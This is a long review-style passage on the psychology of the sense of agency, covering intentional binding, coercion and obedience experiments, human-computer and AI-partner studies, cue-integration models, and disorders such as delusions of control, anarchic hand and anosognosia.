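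### One component of agency?

Defenders of binding can reply that it was never supposed to match people's ratings of their agency. On the two-level account, ratings reflect a judgement of agency, while binding measures the underlying feeling. If both measures gave the same results, there would be little reason to use the more laborious one. This explains the low correlations, but it also means that researchers can't use agreement with ratings, the most obvious check, to show that binding measures a feeling. Most defenders rely instead on the evidence that voluntary action increases binding.

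The largest recent summary supports them on this point. *Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, 2025), which Haggard co-authored, combined 75 studies that used the clock. The shift in the perceived time of the action was modest, while the shift for the outcome was large. Both shifts were larger for more voluntary actions. The outcome shift also depended on which sense people perceived the outcome with, whether it was pleasant or unpleasant, and how long it was delayed.

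Zhao and colleagues conclude that binding has separable components, some specific to movement and others not. They also combined 48 brain-imaging studies of agency and identified areas involved in preparing movement that may underlie both shifts, and other areas that may affect only the outcome's shift. None of these studies measured binding, so the link between these areas and the shifts is inferred. Lush and Dienes had earlier argued that there was little evidence for two processes, because researchers had often found a change in one shift and failed to detect a change in the other. A summary of 75 studies is much less vulnerable to this criticism than a single small experiment.

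The summary of 75 studies is as vulnerable as any one of them to a design flaw they share. If voluntary actions usually make the tone easier to anticipate than the comparison conditions do, people will attend to the clock earlier in most of the studies, and combining the results will make the resulting difference look more certain. All 75 studies used the rotating clock hand that Cao thinks is responsible. The summary is good evidence that people show more binding in the voluntary conditions of these experiments, but it cannot establish whether acting voluntarily is the cause.

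Beliefs about causation may not fully explain intentional binding. A 2022 meta-analysis, reported in the Open Encyclopedia, found that people bind the observed actions of others to their effects, but significantly less than they bind their own. *The Role of Intentional Strength in Shaping the Sense of Agency* (Antusch, Aarts and Custers, 2019) compared two voluntary actions that led to the same neutral tone, and found more binding for the one that people performed with a stronger intention. Participants caused the tone in both cases, so a simple belief about causation should have affected both equally. But a stronger intention might also make people attend more closely or time their action more precisely, which could explain the difference.

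The component that binding tracks may itself have parts. According to the Open Encyclopedia, Borhani and colleagues used binding in 2017 to separate the contribution of moving voluntarily from that of choosing between actions. Moore and Haggard's 2008 experiment suggests a different division. When a tone was likely, people judged their key press to be later, nearer the expected tone, even on trials where no tone came, which suggests prediction. When a tone was less likely, their judgement shifted only if the tone came, so the tone must have changed their judgement of a press that was already over. These results fit the view that the sense of agency draws on both prediction and later inference, but they would also be expected from a general mechanism for linking causes to effects.

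Hoerl and colleagues propose an explanation of why voluntary action increases binding that doesn't treat binding as a measure of agency. They suggest that binding always reflects a belief in causation, and that active involvement strengthens this belief. Someone who watches a button go down and hears a tone may wonder whether a hidden timer controls both. Someone who presses the button whenever she likes, and hears a tone each time, can more or less rule that out, so she has better evidence that the button causes the tone and should show more binding. The rival view is that two mechanisms produce binding, one for causation in general and one for agency, and that their effects add up in voluntary action.

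These two views are hard to test against each other, because almost anything an experimenter does to reduce people's agency also weakens their evidence that they caused the effect. Hoerl and colleagues' explanation has the advantage of needing one mechanism instead of two. It would be in doubt if people showed more binding for their own actions than for observed events that they were equally sure had caused the effect.

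### What a binding result can establish

A binding score is an average over many trials and gives little information about any one of them. In the 2002 experiment, a participant's reports of the same kind of event typically varied from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 57 to 89 milliseconds, while the average binding effect was 61 milliseconds. Even after 40 trials in each of the four blocks, the binding score for one person's key presses would have a standard error of about 21 milliseconds. Researchers therefore cannot use binding to tell whether someone felt in control of a particular action, and they need groups of people or a great many trials to detect modest differences.

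Comparing conditions is more informative. Suppose people show less binding when they give a command to a computer, or act on someone else's orders, than when they press a key freely. The experimenter can conclude that the conditions affected their judgements of time differently. To attribute the difference to agency, she also has to show that the outcome was equally easy to anticipate in both conditions, that people attended to the clock in the same way, and that they were equally sure what caused the outcome. Many experiments control for one or two of these factors, but few control for all three.

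Even a perfectly controlled difference in binding between voluntary and involuntary actions would show only that some information about acting voluntarily had influenced a judgement of time, which can happen without the person feeling any agency. Obhi and Hall's passive participants showed binding without reporting any agency, and a program that averaged two noisy time stamps, weighted by their reliability, would show it too. A controlled difference would support the claim that people register their voluntary actions, in Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss's sense of the word. The further claim that people experience agency more strongly when binding is stronger needs support from their reports, which so far have not provided it consistently.

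Weak binding is also poor evidence that the experience of agency is missing. When the delay varied unpredictably and reached 650 milliseconds, Haggard and colleagues' participants no longer perceived the tone as shifted towards their key press, although they had caused every tone. The young adults in the light bulb experiment still gave high ratings for their part in producing the light after a similar delay of 600 milliseconds.

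## Acting through a computer or on another person's orders

In most of the experiments so far, an event had one obvious cause, even if participants sometimes misidentified it. Outside the laboratory, people often cause events together with other people or machines. A soldier fires because an officer told him to, and a driver steers a car that is also steering itself. The soldier and the driver both affect what happens, so "I did that" is partly true for each.

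### Pressing the key under orders

People who have harmed others sometimes say they were only obeying orders. Courts are suspicious of this defence because it helps the person making it. *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (Caspar, Christensen and colleagues, 2016) tested whether orders also change the experience of acting. The study used intentional binding because participants would find it harder to fake.

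Participants took turns being the victim and the person who acted, who pressed one of two keys. One key earned her money and harmed her partner, who lost money in one group and received a painful electric shock in another. The other key did neither. A tone followed after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds, and she estimated the delay. In the free condition, she chose the key herself while the experimenter looked elsewhere. In the ordered condition, the experimenter stood next to her, watched, and told her before each trial which key to press.

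In an analysis of 52 participants, estimates averaged 370 milliseconds when people chose freely and 437 when they followed orders. Longer estimates mean less binding. In a second experiment, which used only shocks, the averages for 17 participants were 366 milliseconds for free choices and 424.5 under orders. Orders had much the same effect whether participants were told to harm their partner or spare her, so guilt about the shocks is unlikely to explain the difference.

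In the second experiment, participants also rated how responsible they had felt, averaging 87% for free choices and 35% for ordered actions. In a control condition, the averages were 56% for voluntary key presses and 18% for passive movements. Caspar and colleagues found no reliable difference in binding between ordered and passive movements, and suggest that people who obey orders may experience their actions as closer to passive movements. The ratings only partly support this, because participants felt about twice as responsible for ordered actions as for passive movements.

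The brain's early electrical response to the tone was also smaller under orders, at 8.2 microvolts compared with 10.7 after free choices. Caspar and colleagues interpret this as reduced processing of the outcome. If sensory attenuation is used to measure agency, however, the response should be weaker after free choices. Caspar and colleagues reply that their tones came too late after the key press for attenuation to occur. That may be right, but then the direction of the effect alone doesn't indicate whether there was more or less agency.

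An experimenter standing at participants' shoulders could also distract them, which might affect their estimates of time. In *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018), another participant gave the orders instead. Women came in groups of three and took turns as commander, victim and the person pressing the key. The 35 women in the analysis estimated the delay at 437 milliseconds when they chose freely and 487 when they obeyed. This replicates the earlier result without an authority figure, but the commander still stood next to the person she was ordering, and the same research group ran both studies.

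An order also adds an event before the key press, which might affect the estimates whatever the order's content. In a second experiment, the commander sent an instruction on every trial. Participants rated their responsibility at 83% when they were free to ignore the instruction and 37% when they had to follow it, so the added event can't explain why people feel less responsible under orders.

People also differ in how they respond to orders. In *The obedient mind and the volitional brain*, a later study from the group, Caspar, Beyer and colleagues found that greater activity in the medial frontal gyrus, near the midline at the front of the brain, was associated with a greater sense of agency under coercion and higher ratings of responsibility. They suggest that processes involved in planning an action may help preserve a sense of accountability, but the causation could equally run the other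 way.

### Giving the order

If people who obey feel less agency, perhaps those who command them feel more. In the first of the 2018 experiments, the commander also estimated the delay between the other woman's key press and the tone:

| Participant's part | Estimated delay | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Chose and pressed the key | 437 ms | 89% |
| Pressed the key under orders | 487 ms | 41% |
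| Gave the order | 477 ms | 81.5% |
| Watched someone else choose and press | 475 ms | not rated |

Commanders showed no more binding when they gave the order than when they only watched. But they rated themselves almost as responsible as people who had chosen and pressed the key. Caspar and colleagues suggest that commanders know they ought to feel responsible and answer accordingly, even if they don't feel it.

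A simpler explanation for the ratings is that the commander knew she had decided whether her fellow participant would receive a shock. She could correctly call herself responsible on that basis, without reporting any feeling. The binding result is harder to interpret because commanders spoke while the others pressed a key. Commanders therefore lacked the motor command for the key press and the sensations from the finger, which may be what strengthens binding. A lack of binding in someone who hasn't moved is weak evidence of how she experiences her decision.

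### Telling a computer what to do

People give orders to machines more often than to other people. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, October 2026) reports two online experiments on giving orders to a computer. Both adapted an earlier experiment by Roland Pfister and colleagues, in which one person's key press prompted a second person to press another key. In that earlier experiment, the first person showed binding for the second person's response, but neither person showed binding for the final outcome.

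In Didion and colleagues' first experiment, with 35 people in the analysis, a key press produced a beep, then a synthetic voice announced a direction and a square moved that way. The second experiment, with 47 people in the analysis, dropped the beep and turned the task into a game. Participants pressed a key, the voice said "left" or "right", and a small ghost moved that way, gaining or losing 10 points. Participants chose the direction with an arrow key in the specific condition, while in the general condition they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random.

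On each trial, participants estimated the interval either from their key press to the voice or from the voice to the ghost's movement. After a set of 18 trials, they also rated from 0 to 4 how much they had caused the ghost's movement. The ratings were mostly high when they had chosen the direction and mostly low when the computer had. Who chose the direction made no reliable difference to their estimates of either interval.

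Didion and colleagues conclude that participants had a feeling of agency over the voice but not over the ghost's movement, yet judged that they had caused the movement when their instruction was specific. The claim that they had no feeling of agency over the movement is the least secure, because participants never estimated the interval between their own key press and the movement. The interval they estimated began with the computer's voice, so it tests whether people bind a computer's action to its effect.

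The statistics are also a problem. People overestimate short intervals and underestimate long ones, so Didion and colleagues used a regression to remove the effect of length and compared the remaining errors, called residuals, with zero. But the residuals of an ordinary regression average zero over all the trials included in it. If people underestimate both intervals, but one more than the other, one average will still be negative and the other positive. In the second experiment, the averages were −42 milliseconds for the first interval and +31 for the second. Didion and colleagues report that the raw errors in the first experiment showed a similar pattern. These results support a difference between the intervals, but they don't establish that binding was absent from the last one.

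Pressing the space bar caused the ghost to move just as surely as pressing an arrow key did, so participants who denied in their ratings that they caused the movement were wrong if they took the question literally. They probably took it to be about where the ghost went, which only the arrow keys determined. On this reading, people's judgements of agency over a machine's actions depend on whether a different instruction would have produced a different result.

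A computer can also help with an action instead of carrying it out. Didion and colleagues describe an experiment by Coyle and others in which a little assistance preserved people's sense of agency but a lot reduced it, even when it helped them reach their goals. In a master's thesis, Edwards (2025) reports that people felt even less control when a chatbot told them what to do.

### A partner who might step in

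In *Working with an Online Artificial Partner* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026), the computer could do the participant's job for her. Participants had to stop a circle growing on the screen by pressing the space bar. They lost fewer points the later they stopped it, but lost the maximum if they waited until it turned red. In some blocks they worked alone, and in others with "Bobby", a smiling emoji that could also stop the circle. Bobby was a simple program set to respond on 30% of trials, and only once the circle had passed 80% of its full size.

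A tone sounded when the circle stopped, and the circle changed colour 600 to 1,000 milliseconds later. Participants reproduced the gap by holding down the space bar, then rated their control from 1 to 100. Le and colleagues divided the reproduced interval by the real one, so a lower ratio means more binding. They analysed only trials in which the participant stopped the circle. A second experiment used slightly longer gaps and added a condition in which Bobby watched but could not act.

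| | Experiment 1 (123 people): interval | Control | Experiment 2 (102 people): interval | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.98 | 68.7 | 0.89 | 71.6 |
| Bobby watching | – | – | 0.87 | 69.7 |
| Bobby able to act | 0.91 | 63.5 | 0.84 | 62.0 |

With a partner who could act, participants reported less control but showed more binding. In the first experiment, an 800-millisecond gap would have seemed about 56 milliseconds shorter with Bobby than alone. The fall in rated control is well supported. The increase in binding is less certain, although it was statistically significant in both experiments (p = 0.008 and p = 0.005). Le and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit a difference than no difference. For binding, the factor across both experiments was 3, the usual minimum to count as support. For the ratings, it was over 1,000.

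Le and colleagues attribute both effects to Bobby's ability to act. This explanation holds for the ratings, which were clearly higher when Bobby only watched. It is unclear whether it holds for binding, because binding when Bobby watched did not differ reliably from binding in either of the other conditions.

Participants knew who had stopped the circle because the screen showed them before they answered. Le and colleagues suggest that people share responsibility when someone else could have acted. They attribute the increase in binding to choice. A participant working alone had to press the key or lose the maximum, but one working with Bobby could leave it to him, so pressing the key was more of a decision.

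This explanation fits the research on orders, where taking away people's choice reduced binding. It fits Didion and colleagues' results less well, because choosing the ghost's direction had no detectable effect on binding. But the ghost task may not have offered much of a choice, since participants went for the points on 99% of the trials where they could. The two papers agree that ratings and binding don't always change together, but they differ on whether having a choice affects binding. Their tasks also differed, because Didion and colleagues' computer always carried out the final step, while Le and colleagues' participants caused the outcome directly and had a partner who might have done it instead.

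It's also unclear what kind of partner lowers people's ratings of their own control. Le and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot lowered them but a mechanical pump did not, which suggests that the effect depends on people seeing the partner as having intentions. But *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners*, a thesis from the same university, found lower ratings whether participants believed they were working with a person, a robotic avatar or a preprogrammed computer.

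### Weighing the evidence

When several causes contribute to an event, a person needs some way to estimate her own share. James Moore and Paul Fletcher proposed the cue integration account, in which she uses both the comparator model's motor signals and the outside clues that Wegner emphasised, and gives more weight to whichever are more reliable. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) describes this account as a way to avoid a false choice between the two views.

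Reliability here is the same as precision in the account of binding, one divided by the variance. The weight of a cue is its share of the total reliability:

weight of a cue = (1 / variance of the cue) / (sum of 1 / variance over all cues)

Suppose a woman is steering a cursor with a joystick while a program corrects her movements. From the feeling of her hand, she seems to have contributed 80% of the cursor's movement, but this cue is noisy, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. From watching the screen, she seems to have contributed only 30%, and this cue is clearer, with a standard deviation of 10. The variances are 400 and 100, so:

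weight of the motor cue = (1/400) / (1/400 + 1/100) = 0.2

weight of the visual cue = (1/100) / (1/400 + 1/100) = 0.8

combined estimate = 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40%

If glare on the screen raises the standard deviation of the visual cue to 40 points, its variance becomes 1,600, the weights swap, and the estimate becomes 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%. The woman now attributes most of the movement to herself, although her actual contribution and the average value of each cue haven't changed. With the clear screen, the combined estimate has a standard deviation of about 9 points, lower than that of either cue, which is why combining them is worthwhile.

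The account could explain why people who drew a tilted line relied more on the line they saw than on what they felt their hand doing. It may also explain why, in a study by Coyle and colleagues that Limerick and colleagues describe, people showed more binding when they produced a beep by tapping their own arm than by pressing a key. The arm may have supplied an additional cue, but Limerick and colleagues list other explanations too, including a closer match between predicted and actual sensations.

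The main difficulty is that researchers rarely measure the variances separately. Without those measurements, they can explain almost any result afterwards by saying that the more influential cue must have been the more reliable. Constant and colleagues' experiment with the virtual finger was a more direct check, and its results favoured a model in which people don't estimate how reliable their view is.

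The formula also assumes that the cues are about the same thing. If a light comes on a minute after someone presses a switch, she shouldn't average the two times. She should conclude that something else turned on the light. Legaspi and Toyoizumi's *A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency* (2019) adds this step. In their model, a person has noisy information about when she acted and when the outcome occurred, along with a prior belief about whether such actions cause such outcomes. She uses these to infer whether her action was the cause:

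odds that I caused it = prior odds × (probability of these timings if I caused it / probability if I did not)

If the timings are three times as likely when a person caused the outcome as when she did not, prior odds of 9 to 1 that she caused it rise to 27 to 1, a probability of 96%. Prior odds of 1 to 9 rise only to 1 to 3, or 25%. Legaspi and Toyoizumi relate the sense of agency to her confidence that the action caused the outcome, which also depends on how precise her information is. The same inference produces binding, because she estimates the times of two events as closer together when she judges that they belong together. Their model does not require an intention, so it can accommodate binding after unintended movements.

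This account doesn't easily explain Le and colleagues' results. If Bobby's presence made participants less sure that they had stopped the circle, binding should have become weaker. If the message on the screen removed that doubt, binding should have stayed the same. An increase would make sense only if working with Bobby also made people register the timing more precisely, which nobody has tested.

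### When choosing is easy

Some evidence about agency is available before a person acts. In the hidden-arrow experiments, participants felt more control over colours when an arrow they hadn't consciously seen had made the right key easier to choose. Chambon and colleagues suggest that people learn to use ease of choosing as a shortcut for judging control. In everyday life, people who know at once what to do usually also know what will happen next, so an easy choice tends to predict real control, although it didn't in these experiments.

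A brain-imaging version of the task supports the early timing. When the hidden arrow conflicted with the response, people reported less control the more active the angular gyrus, a region towards the back of the brain, was at the moment of choosing. Activity at other times showed no such relationship. The angular gyrus also responds to unexpected outcomes, so it may register both those and difficulty in choosing an action.

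Difficulty in choosing might explain why people feel less control with a partner. People working with Bobby have to consider whether he is about to act, and Le and colleagues suggest that this interferes with their own decisions. But difficulty in choosing can't explain the effect of orders. An order makes it clear which key to press, so people who obey should feel at least as much control as people who decide for themselves, yet they report much less responsibility. Participants in the hidden-arrow experiments were also following instructions, since a visible arrow told them which key to press on every trial. How easily people select an action and how free they were to select another seem to be separate influences on their sense of agency.

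### Agency over decisions

In the shock experiment, the commander makes the decision and another person carries it out by pressing the key. Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, argues that research has neglected agency over decisions. She proposes adding it as a third level to the familiar two, agency over bodily movements and agency over outcomes. Decision-level agency is the experience of originating and committing to a decision, even if no movement follows. Someone who resolves not to send an angry letter would have it.

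Kong thinks the addition is urgent because generative AI can influence people before they act. A person who follows a chatbot's advice still presses the key herself and sees the expected result, so the usual measures would look normal even if the chatbot had shaped her decision. Kong predicts that suggestions from an AI will lower people's ratings of having originated a choice but not change measures of outcome agency. She also predicts that disrupting the prefrontal areas involved in forming intentions will reduce decision-level agency more than the other levels.

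The distinction is sound, and the experiments on orders show why it is useful, but it is less new than the paper suggests. Researchers had already used binding to separate the contribution of choosing from that of moving, and Kong acknowledges the 2016 experiment on orders as an exception to the neglect. A separate measure of the experience of deciding would be new.

Kong's paper is conceptual and reports no new data. Its proposed tests rely mostly on people's ratings of how much a decision was theirs. Decisions without any movement would be the clearest case, but Kong marks that experiment as "to be developed". She cites an experiment by Lopez-Sola and colleagues in which people reported similar agency over a sound whether they believed a movement or a thought had triggered it. But these ratings were about an outcome, and people might have felt that a thought triggered the sound without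 feeling that they had chosen to have it.

Kong says that decision-level agency is not the same as confidence in a decision. To show this, researchers would need to find something that affects ratings of the two differently. For example, an AI could recommend the option a person already prefers. If she became more confident in her choice but felt less that it was her own, the ratings would be measuring different things. If the ratings always rose and fell together, there would be little reason to add a decision level of agency.

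Researchers also have no obvious fact to check the ratings against. An experimenter can establish whether a joystick moved a cursor, but not whether a particular decision came from the person or from a suggestion she had just read. With many people, the experimenter can estimate the suggestion's average effect by showing it to a random half and comparing how often each half chooses the suggested option. If 50% choose it without the suggestion and 70% with it, the suggestion raised the proportion by 20 percentage points. Researchers could then test whether people feel that their decisions are less their own when suggestions have more influence. Until they have such results, decision-level agency is a useful name for something people may experience, but nobody has shown that it can be measured separately.

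## People whose own actions feel caused by someone else

The experiments so far changed healthy people's sense of agency only slightly, and usually for no longer than a trial. Mental illness, brain damage and hypnotic suggestion can change it much more. A person may deny making a movement that she plainly made, or insist that she has raised an arm that is lying still.

### Delusions of control

Schizophrenia affects about one person in a hundred at some point in their lives. Some people with schizophrenia have delusions of control, in which they believe that an outside force is making their movements, even ordinary ones such as combing their hair. *Touching on the cause of delusions* (Blakemore, 2003) quotes a patient whose fingers picked up a pen without being under the patient's control, and who said, "What they do is nothing to do with me." Another patient, quoted in *Agency and Anxiety*,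 believed that a computer in his brain was turning him left and right, and felt he was "being steered around, by whom or what I don't know". He had no doubt that he was the one turning, so his sense of ownership was intact.

Frith (2005) points out in *The neural basis of hallucinations and delusions* that these patients do what they intend to do and don't try to stop it. According to Wegner's theory, they should therefore feel they willed the action, unless they already believed something else was causing it.

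The usual explanation starts from the comparator model. In 1978 the psychiatrist Irwin Feinberg suggested that the brain might use efference copies for thoughts as well as movements, and that a fault in this system could make people's own thoughts and movements seem foreign. Frith developed the idea into an account of delusions of control. Normally, the nervous system weakens the sensations it has predicted, so people hardly notice their arm moving as they reach for a cup. If the prediction fails, the sensations are as vivid as when somebody else lifts the arm, so the movement feels passive and the patient doesn't feel in control of it. According to *Sense of agency and its disturbances*, a review of binding in neurological and psychiatric illness, the fault could be in the prediction or in how the brain compares it with the feedback.

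Frith applies the same reasoning to hearing voices. One patient whispered that a woman's voice knew all about aviation, then said aloud that she had heard "them" say that she knew about aviation. She had apparently mistaken her own whisper for someone else's speech. The auditory cortex usually responds less to sound while a person speaks, but researchers didn't find this reduction in people with schizophrenia, especially those who hear voices.

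### Testing the failed prediction

If patients fail to predict the feel of their own touch, it should feel as strong as anyone else's. In *The perception of self-produced sensory stimuli in patients with auditory hallucinations*, Blakemore, Smith and colleagues (2000) asked people to rate a touch on the left palm that came either from their own right hand or from the experimenter. The participants were healthy people and patients with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or depression. Healthy people felt their own touch as weaker than the experimenter's, and so did patients who neither heard voices nor had passivity experiences, in which thoughts or actions seem to come from outside, but patients with either symptom did not.

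The loss of attenuation seemed to depend on these symptoms and not on schizophrenia itself, as the explanation would predict. But Blakemore and colleagues grouped hearing voices and passivity together, so the result can't be tied specifically to delusions of control. *Evidence for sensory prediction deficits in schizophrenia*, by Shergill, Samson and colleagues, also found significantly less attenuation in patients than in healthy people.

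Jeannerod's group in Lyon tested the prediction using visual feedback. Twenty-nine people with schizophrenia and 29 healthy people moved a joystick under a mirror, in which they saw a computer-drawn hand making the movement. On most of the 180 trials, the computer rotated the movement they saw by 5 to 40 degrees or delayed it by 50 to 500 milliseconds. Participants then said whether it had exactly matched their own. Frith reports that healthy people can detect distortions of more than 15 degrees or 150 milliseconds, and that patients are worse at this, particularly if they have delusions of control. Only six of the Lyon patients had such delusions, too few to give a reliable threshold for them.

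Patients accepted movements that the computer had altered as their own, which fits poorly with the simplest version of the explanation. If their predictions were wrong, they should notice too many mismatches and reject even undistorted movements.

Synofzik and colleagues suggest that the predictions are imprecise, which could explain both results. A vague prediction of a touch would cancel little of the sensation, and a vague prediction of the hand's path would be compatible with many paths on a screen.

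Suppose a healthy woman moves her hand straight ahead while the screen shows it going 20 degrees to the right. If her internal prediction and her view of the screen both have a standard deviation of 5 degrees, the cue integration formula gives them equal weight, and she estimates that her hand went 10 degrees to the right. A patient whose internal prediction has a standard deviation of 10 degrees gives it a weight of only 0.2:

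weight of the prediction = (1/100) / (1/100 + 1/25) = 0.2

estimated direction = 0.2 × 0° + 0.8 × 20° = 16°

The movement on the screen is 10 degrees from where the healthy woman thinks her hand went but only 4 degrees from where the patient thinks his went, so he is more likely to accept the movement as his own.

Synofzik and colleagues base their proposal on two experiments, one with distorted visual feedback and one with intentional binding. In both, patients' predictions appeared imprecise, and the imprecision correlated with the severity of their illness. The paper on the binding experiment, *Altered awareness of action in schizophrenia* (2010), also reports that patients sometimes feel in control of events they didn't cause. A theory based only on mismatches explains how people lose the sense of agency, but not how they come to feel too much of it. A patient who gives little weight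 to his own predictions might make both mistakes, because he has to rely on what is happening around him instead. The correlation doesn't show that imprecise predictions cause the delusions, though, since more seriously ill patients may also take more medication or find it harder to concentrate.

Patients' movements suggest that their forward models are not generally broken. Frith reports that patients tighten their grip at the right moment when they pick up an object or expect something to hit the one they are holding. In an experiment by Knoblich and others, patients drew circles while a computer distorted what they saw. They were worse than healthy people at noticing the distortion, but their hands compensated for it normally. However, patients with delusions of control make very few of the rapid corrections that healthy people make before they receive any feedback from a wrong movement.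 Frith concludes that the automatic use of predictions is intact and that problems arise when patients have to attend consciously to what they are doing. This conclusion fits the drawing and grip results better than it fits the missing corrections, which are also automatic.

It is also unclear whether problems with agency distinguish patients who have these delusions from those who don't. Graham, Waters and colleagues, in *Deficits in Agency in Schizophrenia, and Additional Deficits in Body Image*, found such problems in patients with schizophrenia generally, but those with passivity symptoms also had problems with internal timing and with how they perceived their own bodies. A weakened sense of agency may therefore contribute to delusions of control without being enough to produce them.

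### A hand that acts by itself

People with anarchic hand lose control of a hand but usually don't conclude that an outside force has taken it over. In *The anarchic hand*, Della Sala (2005) describes having dinner with a patient, Mrs GP, and her family. Mrs GP's left hand picked up some leftover fish bones and put them in her mouth. Later, while she was begging it not to embarrass her any more, it grabbed her brother's ice cream. Her right hand tried to intervene, and the ice cream ended up on the floor. She apologised and said her hand had a mind of its own. Another patient couldn't settle on a television channel, because whenever the right hand chose one, the left hand pressed a different button.

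The movements are smooth and look purposeful, and patients never deny that the hand is theirs. *Sense of agency in health and disease*, a review of research on disturbed agency, adds that their other movements still feel voluntary. It also mentions a man whose hand seemed to anticipate his intentions, making a movement before he felt a desire to make it. He did not feel that he had willed the movement, as Wegner's theory predicts when the intention comes afterwards.

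When Della Sala and colleagues reviewed 39 detailed cases of anarchic hand, most of the patients had damage to the inner surface of the frontal lobe opposite the hand, particularly around the supplementary motor area. Neurologists had long blamed damage to the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres connecting the two halves of the brain. In right-handed people, that damage should affect only the left hand, by cutting it off from planning areas in the left hemisphere, but some right-handed patients have an anarchic right hand.

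An experiment with monkeys suggests why damage there would have this effect. The monkeys pressed buttons in a set order, either from memory or by following lights. They made the same movements both ways, but cells in the supplementary motor area were more active when the monkeys worked from memory, and cells in the premotor cortex, further out on the side of the brain, were most active when the monkeys followed the lights. Della Sala argues that if the supplementary motor area is damaged, the hand is left to respond to whatever is within reach. Wolpe, Hezemans and Rowe (2020), in *Alien limb syndrome*, add that the brain gives too much precision to its predictions of what an action would achieve, the opposite of the fault that Synofzik and colleagues propose for schizophrenia.

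Damage to both supplementary motor areas can produce utilisation behaviour, in which people use objects simply because they see them. One of Della Sala's patients peeled and ate an apple that he thought belonged to the examiner. Asked why, he replied, "Because it is here." He had no sense of conflict and wasn't trying to stop himself. Della Sala suggests that people with an anarchic hand are distressed because the undamaged side still gives them some access to what they intended. If so, feeling that a movement isn't one's own depends partly on still having an intention that the movement contradicts.

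### From "not mine" to "someone else's"

Frith recognises that anarchic hand creates a problem for the explanation of delusions of control. A failed match might explain why a patient feels that he didn't make a movement, but not why he thinks somebody else did. Mrs GP, for example, blamed her hand rather than anyone outside her body. Frith also cites people with damage to the parietal lobe, who don't have delusions of control even though they have trouble recognising their own actions in visual feedback and, like patients with those delusions, perform abnormally when they imagine making movements.

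People with depersonalisation feel detached from themselves. *Touching and being touched* quotes one who said that having begun to think about how to reach for a mug "makes me feel less in control of my body". A person with psychosis described feeling "as though someone else must be controlling my movements". The paper attributes both experiences to a failure to weaken sensations from intended movements. If that is right, something else must explain why only the person with psychosis suspected an outside controller.

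In 2005 Frith suggested that the additional factor was an exaggerated sense of agency not specific to the self. The patient doesn't feel in control but has a strong impression that someone is acting, so he concludes that someone else must be. Preliminary results had shown unusually strong intentional binding in schizophrenia. Frith also argued that binding was a sign of agency in general, because it was just as strong when people watched someone else press a button but absent when a machine pressed it.

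Later research contradicts much of this. Buehner found binding with a machine, and the 2022 meta-analysis found that people bind others' actions less than their own. According to Gesundheitsindustrie BW, a German health-industry portal, a team in Tübingen working with Buehner compared 20 healthy people with 20 patients, ten of whom felt controlled by something external. The team reported that binding did not work in patients with delusions of control.

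Frith's proposal has some support that doesn't depend on binding, since people with delusions of persecution see intentions in the movements of abstract shapes where healthy people see none. He also predicted from it that delusions of control should involve actions with an effect, such as pressing a button to sound a tone, but not actions without one. He knew of no study that had tested this.

Synofzik and colleagues give judgement a larger role. In their account, the faulty prediction produces only a vague, strange experience, which some patients then attribute to a particular agent, such as a friend, a neighbour or the devil. This fits the man who felt steered but couldn't say by whom or what. It also explains why patients name different culprits, since each must draw on his own beliefs and circumstances. It doesn't explain why someone would blame the devil rather than conclude that something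 is wrong with his arm, which is far more likely.

Graham and colleagues propose that problems with timing and body perception make patients link their movements too readily to events around them. *The Computational Anatomy of Psychosis* simulates a related error. Reducing sensory attenuation stopped the simulated agent from moving, because sensory evidence that it was not moving outweighed its expectation that it would. Compensating for this allowed it to move again but gave it a false belief about its body. The simulation shows how one fault could produce both a change in movement and a delusion, but nobody has established that patients' delusions arise this way. For now, failed prediction plausibly explains why the movement feels wrong, but it explains much less completely why the patient blames someone else.

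### Feeling a movement that never happened

After a stroke in the right half of the brain, some people deny that their left arm is paralysed. If a doctor asks them to raise it, they may say they have, even though it hasn't moved. Neurologists call this anosognosia for hemiplegia. Many of these patients also ignore things on their left, which might explain why they overlook the arm, but either disorder can occur without the other.

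Frith, Blakemore and Wolpert (2000), in *Abnormalities in the awareness and control of action*, describe two sources of people's awareness of their bodies' position and movement: signals from the skin and muscles, and the motor commands the brain has issued. A paralysed patient's brain may still issue the command to move her arm and predict the movement. If she fails to register that her arm stayed still, the prediction would be her only evidence, and she would feel that her arm had moved. The explanation of phantom limbs that can move is similar, except that this patient also believes the movement is real.

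In 2008, Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues tested the role of intention in eight paralysed patients, four of whom denied their paralysis. They placed a rubber hand where the patients could see it as their own left hand. Sometimes the patients were to move the hand themselves, and sometimes they expected the experimenter to move it or expected no movement. When the rubber hand stayed still, the four who denied their paralysis were more likely to claim it had moved if they had meant to move it. The other four did not make this mistake. Simple confusion or embarrassment about a disability would not explain why intention mattered, though four patients are too few to show how common the effect is.

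People can also mistake an involuntary movement for a voluntary one. *Brain mechanisms underlying automatic and unconscious control of motor action* notes that people with Huntington's disease sometimes make this mistake, and that triggering a movement by stimulating the brain can produce a feeling of will.

### Movements under hypnotic suggestion

A hypnotist tells a woman that her arm is getting lighter and will rise by itself. It rises, and she says she didn't raise it. Nothing is wrong with her brain, and nobody has touched her arm. According to Lush and Dienes, researchers agree that such reports reflect real changes in experience but disagree about the cause.

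According to cold control theory, which Lush and Dienes favour, a hypnotised person who raises her arm in response to a suggestion intends to raise it, but has a false higher-order thought (a thought about her own mental state) that she isn't intending to. According to dissociated control theory, hypnosis weakens the brain's executive control, so the suggestion triggers the movement more or less directly. If so, her impression that she isn't in control is largely correct. Lush and Dienes argue that dissociated control theory conflicts with extensive evidence that people use deliberate mental control when they respond to suggestions.

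Some of the evidence for cold control comes from Libet's clock. People who responded strongly to hypnosis gave later times for their intention to move than others did, on average after they had already moved. People who responded weakly gave the earliest times. This fits the theory's claim that people who respond strongly have poor access to their intentions. Alcohol and magnetic stimulation that disrupted part of the prefrontal cortex also made people more responsive to hypnosis, and both might impair people's awareness of their own mental states.

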